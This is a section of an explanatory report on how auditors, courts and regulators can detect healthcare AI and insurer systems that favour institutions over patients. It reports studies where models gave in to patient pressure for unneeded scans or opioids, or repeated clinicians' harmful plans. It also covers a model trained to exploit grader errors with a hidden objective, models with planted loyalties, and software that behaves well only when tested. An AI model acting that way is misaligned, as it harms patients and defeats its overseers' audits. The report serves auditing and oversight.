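Refused care also leaves few outcomes to count. Hospitals record patients' deaths regardless of who is paying, but when an insurer refuses a scan, nobody learns what it would have found. If Margaret goes home on day 17 and can no longer climb her stairs, no insurance claim will record that. She may pay for private help, move in with her daughter or change insurers, and in each case the insurer's data will show lower spending. A study of readmissions would count her only if she became ill enough to return to hospital.

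Comparing refused patients with approved ones doesn't solve this, because insurers try to refuse the people who need care least. Those people may do well afterwards, and their good results can hide the harm to the few who were wrongly refused.

Comparing institutions with one another also fails when they all change together. Suppose ten insurers each approve 90 percent of requests, and all ten buy the same software. Approvals fall to 87 percent everywhere, and every insurer still looks average. If only nine buy it, the tenth, still at 90 percent, looks lax. Monitoring of deaths has the same weakness in principle, since the expected rate comes from other hospitals' results, but Bristol stood out because most other centres hadn't made the same mistakes. The study of Medicare's WISeR pilot could find a fall in back injections because the programme didn't cover most states. No such comparison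 is possible when most insurers adopt a product within a year or two.

### Do models resist severe harm better?

Two studies from 2026 suggest that language models may themselves be more careful about severe harm than about harm that is mild or spread out. In *SycoEval-EM*, Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 19 models play an emergency doctor, with the relevant guideline in their instructions. Another model played a patient who spent ten exchanges pressing for something the guideline advised against.

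The doctors gave in to 44.0 percent of requests for a computed tomography (CT) scan for a low-risk headache, 37.9 percent of those for antibiotics for viral sinusitis and 27.2 percent of those for opioids for back pain. The patient's tactic made little difference. Frightened patients, patients who cited studies and patients who simply insisted all succeeded between 35 and 40 percent of the time.

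Peng and colleagues suggest that the models respond to how visible the harm is. An opioid overdose is immediate and much discussed, while a needless scan causes a little radiation, a chance of a worrying but harmless finding, and a bill. This is a hypothesis, since requests for opioids, antibiotics and scans also differ in other ways. It fits the results for GPT-5, which refused every request for opioids or antibiotics but agreed to 52 percent of requests for scans. It doesn't explain GPT-5 Mini, which agreed to 56 percent of requests for opioids and 52 percent for scans. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3 Mini never gave in, so the weakness isn't inevitable. The pressure came from patients, not an institution, but a hospital that earns money from scans would have little reason to look for this fault.

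The other study, *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026), gave models 61 published cases, each with a clinician's mistaken plan. The plans contained 246 harmful steps, which physicians graded from mild to potentially fatal. The researchers ran each case 20 times per model, then tested a filter that keeps only advice that appears in more than half of the runs. The table gives the share of these harmful steps that the models repeated, averaged across 21 model configurations.

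| Possible harm | Repeated in at least one run | Repeated in most runs | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 58.4% | 21.8% | 62.7% |
| Moderate | 54.6% | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Severe | 41.0% | 9.7% | 76.3% |
| Death | 32.1% | 5.3% | 83.5% |

The models repeated fewer of the potentially fatal steps to begin with, and the filter removed a larger share of them. In percentage points, however, it removed more of the mild errors (36.6) than of the potentially fatal ones (26.8). The first column counts a step even if it appeared in only one of 20 runs, so the improvement over a single ordinary answer would be smaller. The filter also discarded about a fifth of the helpful steps that models had picked up from expert clinicians.

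A simpler remedy, by contrast, worked less well on severe errors than on milder ones. When Lopez and colleagues told three of the models that the clinician was inexperienced or unsure, the models repeated mild and moderate errors over 60 percent less often, but severe and potentially fatal ones only 20 to 25 percent less often. Remedies therefore differ in whether they protect better against severe harm or milder harm.

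Taking the majority answer from several runs of a model would do little about bias in favor of the institution, because voting removes errors that vary from run to run. A bias from the training or the instructions tends to affect every run, and voting can even strengthen it. If a model recommends the more profitable option in 70 percent of runs, that option will win a vote among 20 independent runs about 95 percent of the time.

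### Where the contrast weakens

Death rates are a disputed measure of quality. *Case-mix and the use of control charts in monitoring mortality rates* (Marshall and Mohammed, 2007) describes a debate over whether monitoring should use crude rates or rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. In the trial on English GPs, death rates varied more than 30-fold even after adjusting for age, and bad medicine can't explain most of that variation. The benefit of alerts is also uncertain. Cecil and colleagues found that the risk of death fell by 61 percent in the nine months after an alert, but alerts go out when results are at their worst, so some of the improvement would have happened anyway.

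Withheld care can also kill, and not all of these deaths show up in the statistics. In most of the severe errors in NOHARM, a model failed to recommend something, and an insurer's refusal can have the same effect. Suppose each of the three additional refusals per 100 patients raises that patient's risk of death from 2 to 3 percent. The average death rate would then rise only to 2.03 percent. That is 300 more deaths per million patients, but detecting the change would take about 3.5 million patients in each group. Bristol and Shipman were detectable partly because the deaths were concentrated in one hospital unit and one doctor's practice. Deaths spread across an insurer's whole membership could be as hard to find as unnecessary scans.

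| Change | Patients needed in each group | What a clear result would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths rise from 2% to 3% | 3,900 | Whether the patients were sicker |
| Approvals fall from 90% to 87% | 1,800 | Whether the additional refusals were wrong |
| Readmissions rise from 15% to 15.3% | 230,000 | Whether the refusals caused the rise |
| Deaths rise from 2% to 2.03% | 3.5 million | Whether the refusals caused the rise |

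## Tests that can reveal whose interests a system serves

A fall in approvals or a rise in diagnoses can have causes other than an institution's finances. To show that the finances caused it, a tester has to change them while the patient stays the same, or compare decisions with a standard that the institution didn't supply. There are several ways to do this, but all of them leave some room for an innocent explanation, and an institution can pass any one of them and still keep the bias.

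### The training target

The simplest audit is to identify what a model predicts and compare its scores with a separate measure of need, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the care-management algorithm. If the scores follow cost more closely than illness, that suggests bias, unless the buyer only wanted a budget forecast. The vendor knows which outcome the model was trained to predict and the hospital holds the patient records, but outside researchers seldom have access to both.

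A clinic can pass this audit and still select patients for financial reasons at a later step. Suppose its new model ranks patients by illness, and the 500 sickest qualify for a nurse. If managers then remove patients whose insurers don't share savings with the clinic, the model passes but the programme is still biased. An auditor should therefore compare patients' needs with who gets a nurse.

### The same patient with a different payer

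Language models allow a more direct test, because a tester can present the same patient twice and change only the financial incentives. Basu's experiment made a similar comparison, changing only the patient's stated values. A tester could instead change the patient's insurer, how the clinic earns its money, or a line in the operator's instructions. The growth hormone demonstration explicitly told GPT-4 which side to take, so a realistic test should use the milder wording a hospital or insurer would use.

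Suppose a tester writes cases of recent back pain in which a scan and waiting are both defensible. Each case appears once at a clinic paid by fee-for-service and once at a clinic paid by capitation. Only the pairs in which the recommendation switches reveal a direction. The number of pairs needed is roughly:

*pairs ≈ 8 × s ÷ Δ²*

Here *s* is the share of pairs that switch in either direction, and *Δ* is the share that switch towards the institution's interest minus the share that switch against it. The 8 is (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, which assumes the same significance level and chance of detection as Lehr's formula. If 8 percent of pairs switch towards the profitable option and 2 percent switch the other way, the tester needs 8 × 0.10 ÷ 0.06², or about 222 pairs. Without pairing, distinguishing a scan rate of 50 percent from one of 56 percent would take about 1,100 cases in each group.

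In those 222 pairs, the tester would expect about 18 switches towards the profitable option and four the other way. If payment made no difference, each of the 22 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in 230 tests. The 222 cases have to be different patients, because running 22 patients ten times each would mostly measure how the model handles those 22.

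The payer can also affect which advice is best for the patient. If his plan won't cover a scan for four weeks, waiting may save him a large bill. The tester can rule out this explanation by stating in both versions that the plan covers either option immediately and the patient pays nothing, so that only the clinic's income differs.

Anyone with an account can run this test on a general chatbot. Testing a hospital's product also requires the hospital's instructions, documents and settings, since any of these could contain the bias.

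Software that always favours the institution would pass a test that compares pairs of cases with different payment details. If a tool recommends the clinic's own scanner regardless of payment, its recommendation will be the same for both cases in each pair. To catch this, the tester has to replace the operator's instructions with neutral ones and run the cases again. If the bias comes from training, neutral instructions won't reveal it, and the tester needs another model or a panel of clinicians for comparison. A vendor could also make its software behave well on anything that looks like a test, as Volkswagen did with emissions, so some cases should arrive through the same channel as real ones.

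### Labels and logs

Goldberg and colleagues want clinical AI tools to carry a "Values In the Model" label showing the results of tests like these. The label would draw on a large library of vignettes that put values in conflict, such as one about a patient who prefers a treatment that is unlikely to work. Clinicians, patients, insurers, hospital leaders, ethicists and others would answer the same vignettes as the model. The label might then show that the model's answers usually match those of most insurers and differ from those of most patients.

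Developers would fill in other parts of the label, including whether they designed the system to advise from a particular viewpoint, such as that of a provider trying to maximise fee-for-service income. The label would also distinguish choices linked to a payment model from choices made on behalf of an individual patient.

A system's agreement with insurers wouldn't prove bias, because insurers and guidelines often both recommend waiting. A single overall score could also mislead. In Basu's study, GPT-5.2 rated its default advice 4 out of 5 for aggressiveness in the heart case and 3 in the cancer case. This is only one case of each kind, but it suggests a label would need separate results for different areas of medicine. Basu notes that the symposium behind the proposal found no existing organisation with the combined expertise to run it.

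A developer could pass the test by training a model on the vignettes. Goldberg and colleagues expect widely used test cases to end up in training data anyway, so they recommend replacing them periodically. But a label describes only the model as it was tested, and a hospital can add an instruction the next day that could change how the model behaves.

*A Global Log for Medical AI* (2025) proposes MEDLOG, a system for logging what medical AI does, which could help show whose interests the AI serves. Each record has nine fields, which cover the model, its user, its inputs and outputs, and what happened afterwards. If the record includes the operator's instructions, an auditor could check whether recommendations shifted after those instructions changed, or rerun an old case with a different payer. But the hospital would normally control the log, and could keep a complete record that no outsider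 reads. It could also leave out the instructions, which an auditor would most want to see.

### Auditing a model for hidden objectives

AI developers have begun to test whether auditors can find a model's hidden objective. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in the automated graders that developers use to reward good answers. For example, it added chocolate to recipes where it didn't belong because it had learned that the graders gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. The team that failed could only send the model questions and had no access to its internal workings or training data.

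*AuditBench* (2026) extends the exercise to 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour, including secret political loyalties. The way the researchers trained in a behaviour strongly affected how hard it was to find.

A hospital that buys a medical product is usually in the same position as the team that failed. Its task is also harder, because the teams knew there was something to find, and a slight preference for one of two reasonable scans is less noticeable than a habit of adding chocolate. Even an auditor with full access could misread the evidence. Activity inside a model that relates to billing may only represent information about billing, so the auditor would have to show that this activity changes the recommendation.

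These methods would be most useful if a vendor had trained a commercial preference into the model. They would not detect a preference that came from a threshold outside the model, or from clinic staff routinely keeping whichever version leads to the fewest unpaid bills. A vendor could therefore submit an unbiased model for audit and put the bias in the software around it. Reading the operator's instructions takes much less work than examining a model's internal workings, so an auditor should do it first.

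### Diagnoses without treatment

An auditor can test billing software by comparing the diagnoses on the bill with the care that usually follows them. A serious diagnosis without the usual treatment suggests that someone may have recorded it for the payment. The Blue Cross researchers compared anaemia diagnoses with transfusions in this way. The comparison is imperfect because doctors can treat anaemia without a transfusion.

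Acute stroke is a better test case because someone having a stroke almost always needs a hospital. The US health department's inspector general looked for Medicare Advantage members with an acute stroke diagnosis but no matching hospital record. In a sample of 97 members, medical records supported none of the diagnoses, according to Mondaq's *OIG Focuses on Prevention in New Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Report*. The inspector general estimated potential overpayments of $462 million in 2021. The unsupported diagnoses could still be honest mistakes, since a doctor's office could record an old stroke as a new one.

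The choice of sample can greatly change the result. In an audit of a Humana plan, the HHS Office of Inspector General found that records did not support the diagnosis in 202 of 240 sampled cases, or 84 percent. By contrast, UnitedHealth Group announced that records supported 99 percent of 494 diagnoses from 200 of its home visits in 2025. Both figures could be right, because the government's auditors sampled only diagnoses they considered high-risk, while the consultants UnitedHealth hired took a random sample of visits.

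Becker's *UnitedHealth* reports that the consultants could not confirm 17 of the diagnoses from the visit records alone. UnitedHealth then searched the patients' wider care history, and the consultants accepted 12 of the 17. Searching again for evidence to support the unconfirmed diagnoses, without also searching for evidence against the accepted ones, can raise the score but not lower it.

The review also checked whether a record supported each diagnosis, but the insurer's own visitor wrote part of that record. A stricter test would check whether anyone treated the condition during the following year. Some chronic illnesses only need watching, so a few untreated diagnoses would be normal. An insurer could pass this test too, by arranging a cheap follow-up for every diagnosis. Patients might then have appointments they don't need, just to make the billing look right.

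Medicare can run the first comparison because it receives the claims, but it must ask insurers and doctors for the charts. The inspector general still requests charts, and its September 2026 audits of one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan found almost $180 million in overpayments over two years (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*).

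### Jumps at a date or a threshold

If decisions are dated, an analyst can check whether they changed suddenly when an institution adopted new software. The studies of scribes at UCSF and of WISeR each did this with a comparison group. Such a study can still reach the wrong conclusion if something else, such as a guideline or a contract, changed at the same time.

A threshold can provide a closer comparison. In the hypothetical eviCore example, a request that scores 79 goes to a reviewer and one that scores 81 gets automatic approval, although the two patients should be nearly identical. If reviewers refuse 12 percent of the requests that score 79, the threshold explains almost all of the difference in refusals between the two groups. The analyst can then compare the patients' later health. If those just below the threshold do worse, the reviews are probably withholding care that patients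 need. If a large enough sample shows no difference, the reviews may be removing waste.

Forecasts of how long patients will stay allow a similar test. If 1,000 nursing facility stays all had a forecast of 17 days, and 60 ended on day 16, 190 on day 17 and 60 on day 18, then about 130 stays ended on day 17 for some reason other than the patients' gradual recovery. This spike would show that the forecast affects discharges, but not that patients left too early, because facilities might have arranged transport and home help around the forecast date.

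Insurers have the data for these tests, but outsiders mostly don't. HHS OIG has recommended that CMS regularly collect data on each request, including the type of service and the contractor that handled it. According to KFF, CMS began a pilot in 2026 to collect more detail by plan and service and expects to require this detail from 2027, but the data won't be available for several years. Totals for each plan would help with before-and-after comparisons, but the threshold test needs the score of every request.

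An institution can hide a jump by making the change gradually. If a company raises its threshold by one point a month, no month will look unusual. An institution can also introduce the software in the same week as a new medical policy, which makes it very hard to tell which caused the jump.

### What a 90 percent overturn rate leaves out

The share of appeals that succeed does not by itself show how many denials were wrong, because patients don't appeal every denial. Suppose an insurer denies 1,000 requests, patients appeal 100 of the denials and the insurer reverses 90. The overturn rate is 90 percent, but nobody has reexamined the other 900 denials. The table shows three possibilities, assuming that every reversal corrected a mistake and every failed appeal deserved to fail.

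| Who appeals | Wrong denials among the 100 appealed | Wrong denials among the other 900 | Share of all denials that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone with a good case | 90 | 0 | 9% |
| Most people with a good case | 90 | 40 | 13% |
| A typical mix of patients | 90 | 810 | 90% |

The true share could even be below 9 percent, because a reversal doesn't always mean the denial was wrong. A doctor may send a missing record only after the denial. KFF also points out that an insurer may reverse a denial to keep the case from going to an independent reviewer, whose disagreement would lower the plan's public quality rating.

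A random sample of denials includes those that patients accepted, so it avoids the bias that comes from studying only appealed denials. The best available model is the HHS inspector general's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (2022), which sampled 250 denials from the first week of June 2019, of which 247 were eligible.

Coding experts compared each request with the rules the insurer had cited. If the case depended on medical necessity, a physician in a suitable specialty read the records. The physician could settle the case alone if they thought the care unnecessary, but otherwise had to discuss it with a panel of three. The denial then counted as wrong only if the panel agreed that the patient needed the care and the request met Medicare's other rules. This procedure gave insurers the benefit of the doubt, so the result is more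 convincing than a single reviewer's opinion.

The review's estimate that 13.3 percent of denials were wrong has a 95 percent confidence interval of 8.9 to 19.3 percent. The interval is wide partly because the inspector general sampled a smaller share of denials from the largest insurers to limit their paperwork. Each sampled case represented about 104 denials at the two insurers with the most denials, compared with about 21 at the nine with the fewest.

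The review also shows that appeals corrected few wrong denials. Insurers reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed, but within three months they had reversed only an estimated 343 of that week's 1,631 wrong denials, about a fifth.

One of the denials that stood was for a $297 lower-back MRI for a 91-year-old patient with sciatica. The insurer refused because the patient hadn't completed six weeks of treatment. The panel judged the scan necessary for planning treatment, and Medicare's national rule on MRIs has no such waiting period. But the inspector general couldn't tell whether CMS would have considered all such denials improper, because CMS lets insurers add criteria that are evidence-based and don't contradict Medicare's rules.

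The insurers' association, AHIP, called the report misleading because insurers had approved 95 percent of requests in 2018, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022). The approval rate is relevant to how often patients are denied, but it doesn't make the denials more accurate.

### Blinding the reviewers and counting both kinds of error

The 2022 review measured errors, which are not necessarily evidence of bias. The reviewers could also see the insurers' reasons for each denial, which could have inclined them to agree or to look for faults. A stronger test would hide the insurers' decisions from reviewers and mix denied requests with approved ones. If the errors were honest mistakes, the reviewers should find wrong approvals as well as wrong denials, and the balance between them shouldn't depend on price. A bias towards savings would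 produce relatively more wrong denials for a $24,000 rehabilitation stay than for a cheap service that is just as hard to judge. The main problem would be finding services that are equally hard to judge, since expensive care often goes to patients with complicated illnesses.

Few organisations can demand the files. CMS audits samples of denials, but HHS OIG notes that it doesn't calculate what share were inappropriate. CMS also conducted fewer audits in 2025 because of a contract dispute, according to its *CY 2025 Part C and Part D Program Audit and Enforcement Report*.

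The inspector general's June 2026 reports on post-acute care counted decisions without re-examining them. They found patterns that need explaining, such as insurers denying 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in nursing homes, compared with 11 percent from everyone else (HHS OIG). But in a passage reproduced by the blog Awesome Capital (2026), the inspector general's staff wrote that "no specific denial rate is expected or correct" and that they plan to review a sample of case files next. In September the office announced another study, *MAOs' Use of Prior Authorization for Part B Drugs* (HHS OIG, 2026), which will examine insurers' documents on drugs that doctors administer.

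An institution can pass a review by choosing what the review covers. In November 2026, UnitedHealth published an outside assessment of how its insurance arm writes medical policies. UnitedHealth Group's *Our Commitment to Strong Performance and Progress* (2026) says the reviewers found an "industry-leading approach". But *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) points out that the assessment didn't cover how staff apply the policies to patients. An insurer could have excellent written policies and still send too many requests to reviewers under pressure to refuse them.

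A small bias can also stay within the margin that examiners allow for mistakes. When the Missouri Department of Commerce and Insurance examined one insurer, it used a national benchmark error rate of 7 percent for claims. An insurer that wrongly refused 5 percent of claims and never wrongly paid one would be under that benchmark. Examiners could detect the bias by counting how many errors favoured the insurer. If honest mistakes were equally likely to go either way, all ten errors in a sample of ten would favour the insurer only about once in 1,000 samples.

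Slow reviews also let institutions argue that their practices have since changed. The 2022 report described denials from 2019. When the June 2026 reports appeared with figures from 2024, an advocacy group for Medicare Advantage replied that insurers had since dropped more than 15 percent of their prior authorizations in the programme, according to MedCity News (2026). The reply may be accurate, but a drop in prior authorizations doesn't show how many of the remaining denials are wrong.

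### Deciding by lot

A randomised rollout addresses an innocent explanation that most other tests leave open, that the patients or circumstances were different. A hospital group could choose by lot which clinics get a treatment-advice tool first. If those clinics then ordered more of the better-paid treatments than the others did, and their patients were no healthier, the group would have good reason to suspect bias. But if their patients were healthier, doctors may have been ordering too little before.

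Detecting a rise in scans from 50 to 55 percent would take about 1,600 patients in each group if every patient were independent. The usual correction for patients who share a clinic is:

*multiplier = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ*

Here *m* is the number of patients per clinic, and *ρ* measures how similar patients at the same clinic are. With 100 patients per clinic and a *ρ* of 0.02, the multiplier is 2.98, so the trial needs about 4,800 patients, or 48 clinics, in each group.

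An insurer could run a much smaller trial by drawing lots only among requests where its new software changes the decision. It would keep its old review process running alongside the software for a while, and a lottery would approve half of the requests that the old process would approve and the software would refuse. Nobody would get less care than the software alone would have allowed. Because the records would identify the additional refusals, about 260 patients in each half would be enough in the earlier example of readmissions. If three in every 100 requests were of this kind, the insurer would have enough patients after about 17,000 requests, whereas comparing all its members before and after the change would take 460,000.

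Some refused patients would appeal and get the care anyway. The analyst should still count them as refused, which makes the measured harm smaller but keeps the comparison fair. Only the insurer, its vendor or a government programme could run such a trial. An insurer that wanted a good result could use a lenient threshold during the trial and tighten it afterwards, so the trial would have to continue for as long as the software is in use.

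### Trying out rules in a simulated hospital

A simulation can show how healthcare providers might seek extra income after a regulator closes one route to it. *Healthcare Mechanisms from Policy-as-Code Search under Strategic Provider Response* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulated hospital called Medi-Sim. An administrator sets the rules for payment, bonuses and capacity, and care teams respond by changing how they code, which patients they accept or delay, how much effort they make and how they divide resources.

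Stricter billing audits reduced upcoding, but the teams' preference for easy patients more than doubled. When the administrator gave money and quality equal weight, upcoding and rejections fell, but delays shifted almost entirely to complicated patients, whose delay rate was 0.29, compared with 0.01 for simple cases. The teams' measured performance also moved in the opposite direction to patients' true health, and larger bonuses made this worse.

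Wang and colleagues then had a language model rewrite the hospital's rules in code that an auditor can read line by line. When they scored the rules on profit alone, the upcoding rate rose from 0.76 to 0.81. When the score also included the hospital's reputation and penalties for upcoding, rejections and unsafe waits, the rewritten rules eliminated upcoding, halved rejections and earned about 75 percent as much money as the rules scored on profit alone.

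All the patients were synthetic, and the teams followed fixed formulas that assume they respond to money, so the numbers can't be used to predict what a real hospital would do. The language model also failed to find the better rules when it started from neutral ones. But the shift from coding to patient selection matches what economists would expect, so after a crackdown on upcoding, auditors should check whether complicated patients have begun to wait longer or go elsewhere.

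## What the law requires institutions to disclose

Most tests for institution-serving bias need the institution's own records, such as its software's predictions, its thresholds and how it judges its staff. A few laws can force an institution to hand these over. Many others require only that a qualified person approve each refusal, which an institution can arrange without revealing what its software is meant to achieve. In the lawsuit over nH Predict, which forecasts how long UnitedHealth's members will need nursing care, the plaintiffs are using a promise about who makes decisions to find out what the company wanted from the software.

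### The nH Predict lawsuit

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old Wisconsin man who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2025), because the Medicare Act overrides most state law on how Medicare Advantage plans operate. The two contract claims survived because he could decide them by reading the insurer's documents, in which it promised that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about members' care.

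The case therefore depends much more on who made the decisions than on whether they were good. If physicians made them, UnitedHealth could win even if those physicians refused care that patients needed. Another insurer could avoid this kind of claim by promising less in its documents.

Medicare normally requires patients to complete four levels of appeal before they sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim waived the requirement because they alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and that it paid the few claims that came close to the final level. He had to assume at that stage that these allegations were true. If they are, hardly any patient could have reached a court that could order the company to disclose its files.

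UnitedHealth describes a very different process in its *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). Its subsidiary naviHealth employs about 2,000 care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, who can approve care but can't refuse it. About 122 physicians make all the refusals, without relying on nH Predict. The coordinators do use its forecast to help choose when to review whether a patient still qualifies for coverage.

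A forecast that leads to earlier and more frequent reviews could shorten stays even if a physician makes every decision and never sees the forecast. Suppose a patient still needs care, and each review has a 5 percent chance of wrongly ending her coverage. Over four independent reviews, the risk rises to about 19 percent. UnitedHealth replies that coordinators use their clinical judgement to set the schedule, and that Medicare requires periodic assessments anyway.

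In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on which records the company must give the plaintiffs. The table summarises the court's *Order* (2026).

| Subject | UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Its development goals, its expected benefits, who built it and whether they meant it to replace physicians' decisions | Its data, rules and source code, and the medical guidelines behind it |
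| Money | The savings on post-acute care that the company projected when it bought naviHealth | The group's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of coordinators and physicians who make post-acute care recommendations | Disciplinary records of other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | The members of its AI Review Board and the board's records on nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |

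Some of the records go back to January 2017, two and a half years before naviHealth began managing care for UnitedHealthcare's members. The plaintiffs can therefore compare staff incentives and denials before and after the company adopted the tool.

These records may reveal what UnitedHealth wanted from nH Predict, but they probably won't show whether it predicts stays that are too short. If the model was trained on stays that an insurer had cut short, the plaintiffs would need the training data to prove it, and Elkins found that data irrelevant to a contract claim. The public may learn even less. ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* notes that the materials won't be publicly available, although later filings or a trial could make some of them public.

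UnitedHealth got until April 29 to produce the records after citing their volume, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until December 31, 2026 to ask to represent all affected members, and said the case should be ready for trial by December 2027. In September the court extended one deadline by a month and told the parties to propose new dates for others, so the schedule may be delayed.

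The court's *Minute Entry* (2026) from that hearing also let UnitedHealth add a defence, the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from recovering part of a price that a regulator has approved. The plaintiffs want compensation for premiums they say were too high because members paid for clinician reviews they didn't get. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) cites an earlier Minnesota case in which the doctrine didn't protect a practice that the company had never disclosed to the regulator. What UnitedHealth told Medicare about nH Predict could therefore affect how much it might owe. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing in its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026).

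### Medicare's rules on algorithms

Since 2024, Medicare Advantage plans have had to base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. CMS explained in a February 2024 memo, which the hospitals' association published as *CMS FAQs on 2024 Medicare Advantage Rule* (2024), that algorithms may assist with these decisions. But according to the Association of American Medical Colleges, an algorithm breaks the rules if it relies on a larger data set instead of the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes. Under the memo, an insurer may also forecast a patient's length of stay in post-acute care, but it can't end coverage on the forecast alone and must reassess the patient first.

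Insurers must also publish their coverage criteria online, and they can't use automated systems to change or add to them, as Upturn (2024) points out. Patients can quote these criteria in an appeal, but they can't learn from them which requests the software sends for closer review or what targets managers set for staff. Margaret's insurer could publish its criteria, reassess her on day 16 and have a physician sign the refusal, and still press its coordinators to keep stays close to 17 days.

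CMS proposed specific restrictions on AI for 2026 but left them out of the final rule, according to Skilled Nursing News' *CMS Rule Fails to Put Restrictions on Medicare Advantage Plans' AI Use* (2025). The American Society of Hematology noted that the final rule also omitted proposals on insurers' internal criteria and on making those criteria public. The 2027 rule, published in April 2026, eases some documentation and reporting duties as part of wider deregulation, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes CY 2027 Medicare Advantage and Part D Rule* (2026).

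Since January 2026, a separate CMS rule has required insurers to give a specific reason when they refuse prior authorization for a service. They must also publish yearly totals of approvals, refusals and successful appeals. These totals would show a sudden fall in approvals but not its cause.

### State laws

California's Physicians Make Decisions Act (SB 1120), which took effect in January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse care as medically unnecessary. Software that helps with the review must consider the individual patient and can't rely solely on data about a group. Insurers must describe their use of such software in written policies and let state regulators inspect the tools.

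The right to inspect is the more useful part for detecting bias, because an inspector could ask to see a threshold and every change to it. But the act doesn't require insurers to publish what they set their software to optimise. Texas similarly bars automated systems from making any part of a refusal and lets the insurance commissioner audit how insurers use them. Nebraska requires insurers to disclose that they use AI in these reviews, but a patient who learns this still doesn't know whether the AI flags unsafe care, expensive care or missing paperwork.

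Another California law requires clinics to tell patients when generative AI wrote a message about their health, unless a licensed clinician has read and reviewed it.

Many patients also fall outside state laws. For Medicare Advantage, federal standards override state law except on licensing and solvency, under the same provision that defeated most of the claims against UnitedHealth. California's act is therefore unlikely to help someone in Margaret's position. Federal law also exempts the health plans of many large employers, which pay the claims themselves, from state insurance rules.

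### Rules for clinical software

A federal anti-discrimination rule has covered "patient care decision support tools" since May 2025. Hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding must not discriminate by race, sex, age, disability or national origin when they use these tools. They must also make reasonable efforts to find tools that use these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

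The care-management algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, so the required search for inputs like race would probably have missed it, although the general ban on discrimination would still have applied. When the health department issued the rule, it said that this provision did not cover tools for billing, coding and scheduling patients. Software that withheld useful care equally from every group would comply with the rule.

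The rules for medical-records software come closer to revealing a tool's objective. Since January 2025, developers of certified software have had to let users see 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its purpose, its output, its training data and who funded its development. If Practice Fusion had truthfully disclosed who funded its pain alert, doctors would have known that a drug company paid for it. But users may see much less information about the hospital's own tools and those it buys from other companies. In December 2025 the federal office responsible for these requirements proposed removing them to reduce the burden on developers.

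The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has little authority over administrative tools. A 2016 law excludes software from the definition of a device if it is used for billing, appointment schedules or the analysis of past claims to predict future use of care. This exclusion covers most coding software and models that predict cost. The law also excludes some software that advises doctors, if they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. When a tool counts as a device, the FDA examines whether it is safe and effective for its intended use, so a tool that always chose the more profitable of two safe scans could pass.

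### Kickbacks, false claims and public records

The federal anti-kickback law makes it a crime to pay or accept money in return for steering patients in federal programmes towards a product or service. The law fit the Practice Fusion case because an outside company paid for the advice. If a hospital sets its own software to favour its own scanner, there may be no outside payment to prosecute.

Under the False Claims Act, organisations that knowingly bill the government for something false can owe three times the government's loss. Employees have a reason to come forward because they can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15 to 30 percent of the money recovered. An engineer who knew that medical coding software added false diagnoses could bring such a case. The law is much less useful when the diagnoses are true but selected for revenue, or when an insurer refuses care and no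 false bill exists.

Public records laws can require more disclosure, but only when a public body is involved. In March 2026 EFF sued for records on WISeR, Medicare's prior authorization pilot. It asked for the contracts, any tests of the software for accuracy, bias or invented information, and any audits. CMS has released about 1,000 pages, including contracts and internal status reports, and is still producing more. EFF says important questions remain about the AI systems.

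The records showed how little vendors lose for low quality scores and how unready one vendor's software was, neither of which CMS had publicised. If the vendors had worked for a private insurer, EFF couldn't have used this law to demand the insurer's files. Federal agencies can also withhold trade secrets and confidential business information, so the most useful details about the software may stay private.

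### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classifies software that assesses risk or sets prices for health insurance as high-risk. It also covers software that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential services, including healthcare, and AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment before sale. Developers of high-risk systems must document, among other things, what the system is designed to optimise for. Authorities can demand this documentation, but the public can't. An American regulator with the same power could ask for nH Predict's objective without waiting for a patient to sue.

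The insurance category covers risk and pricing, not decisions about claims. A private European insurer's tool for ending nursing care might therefore fall outside it, while similar software used for a public health scheme might be covered. The duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for insurance and August 2027 for devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028, so there is little experience of how well they work.

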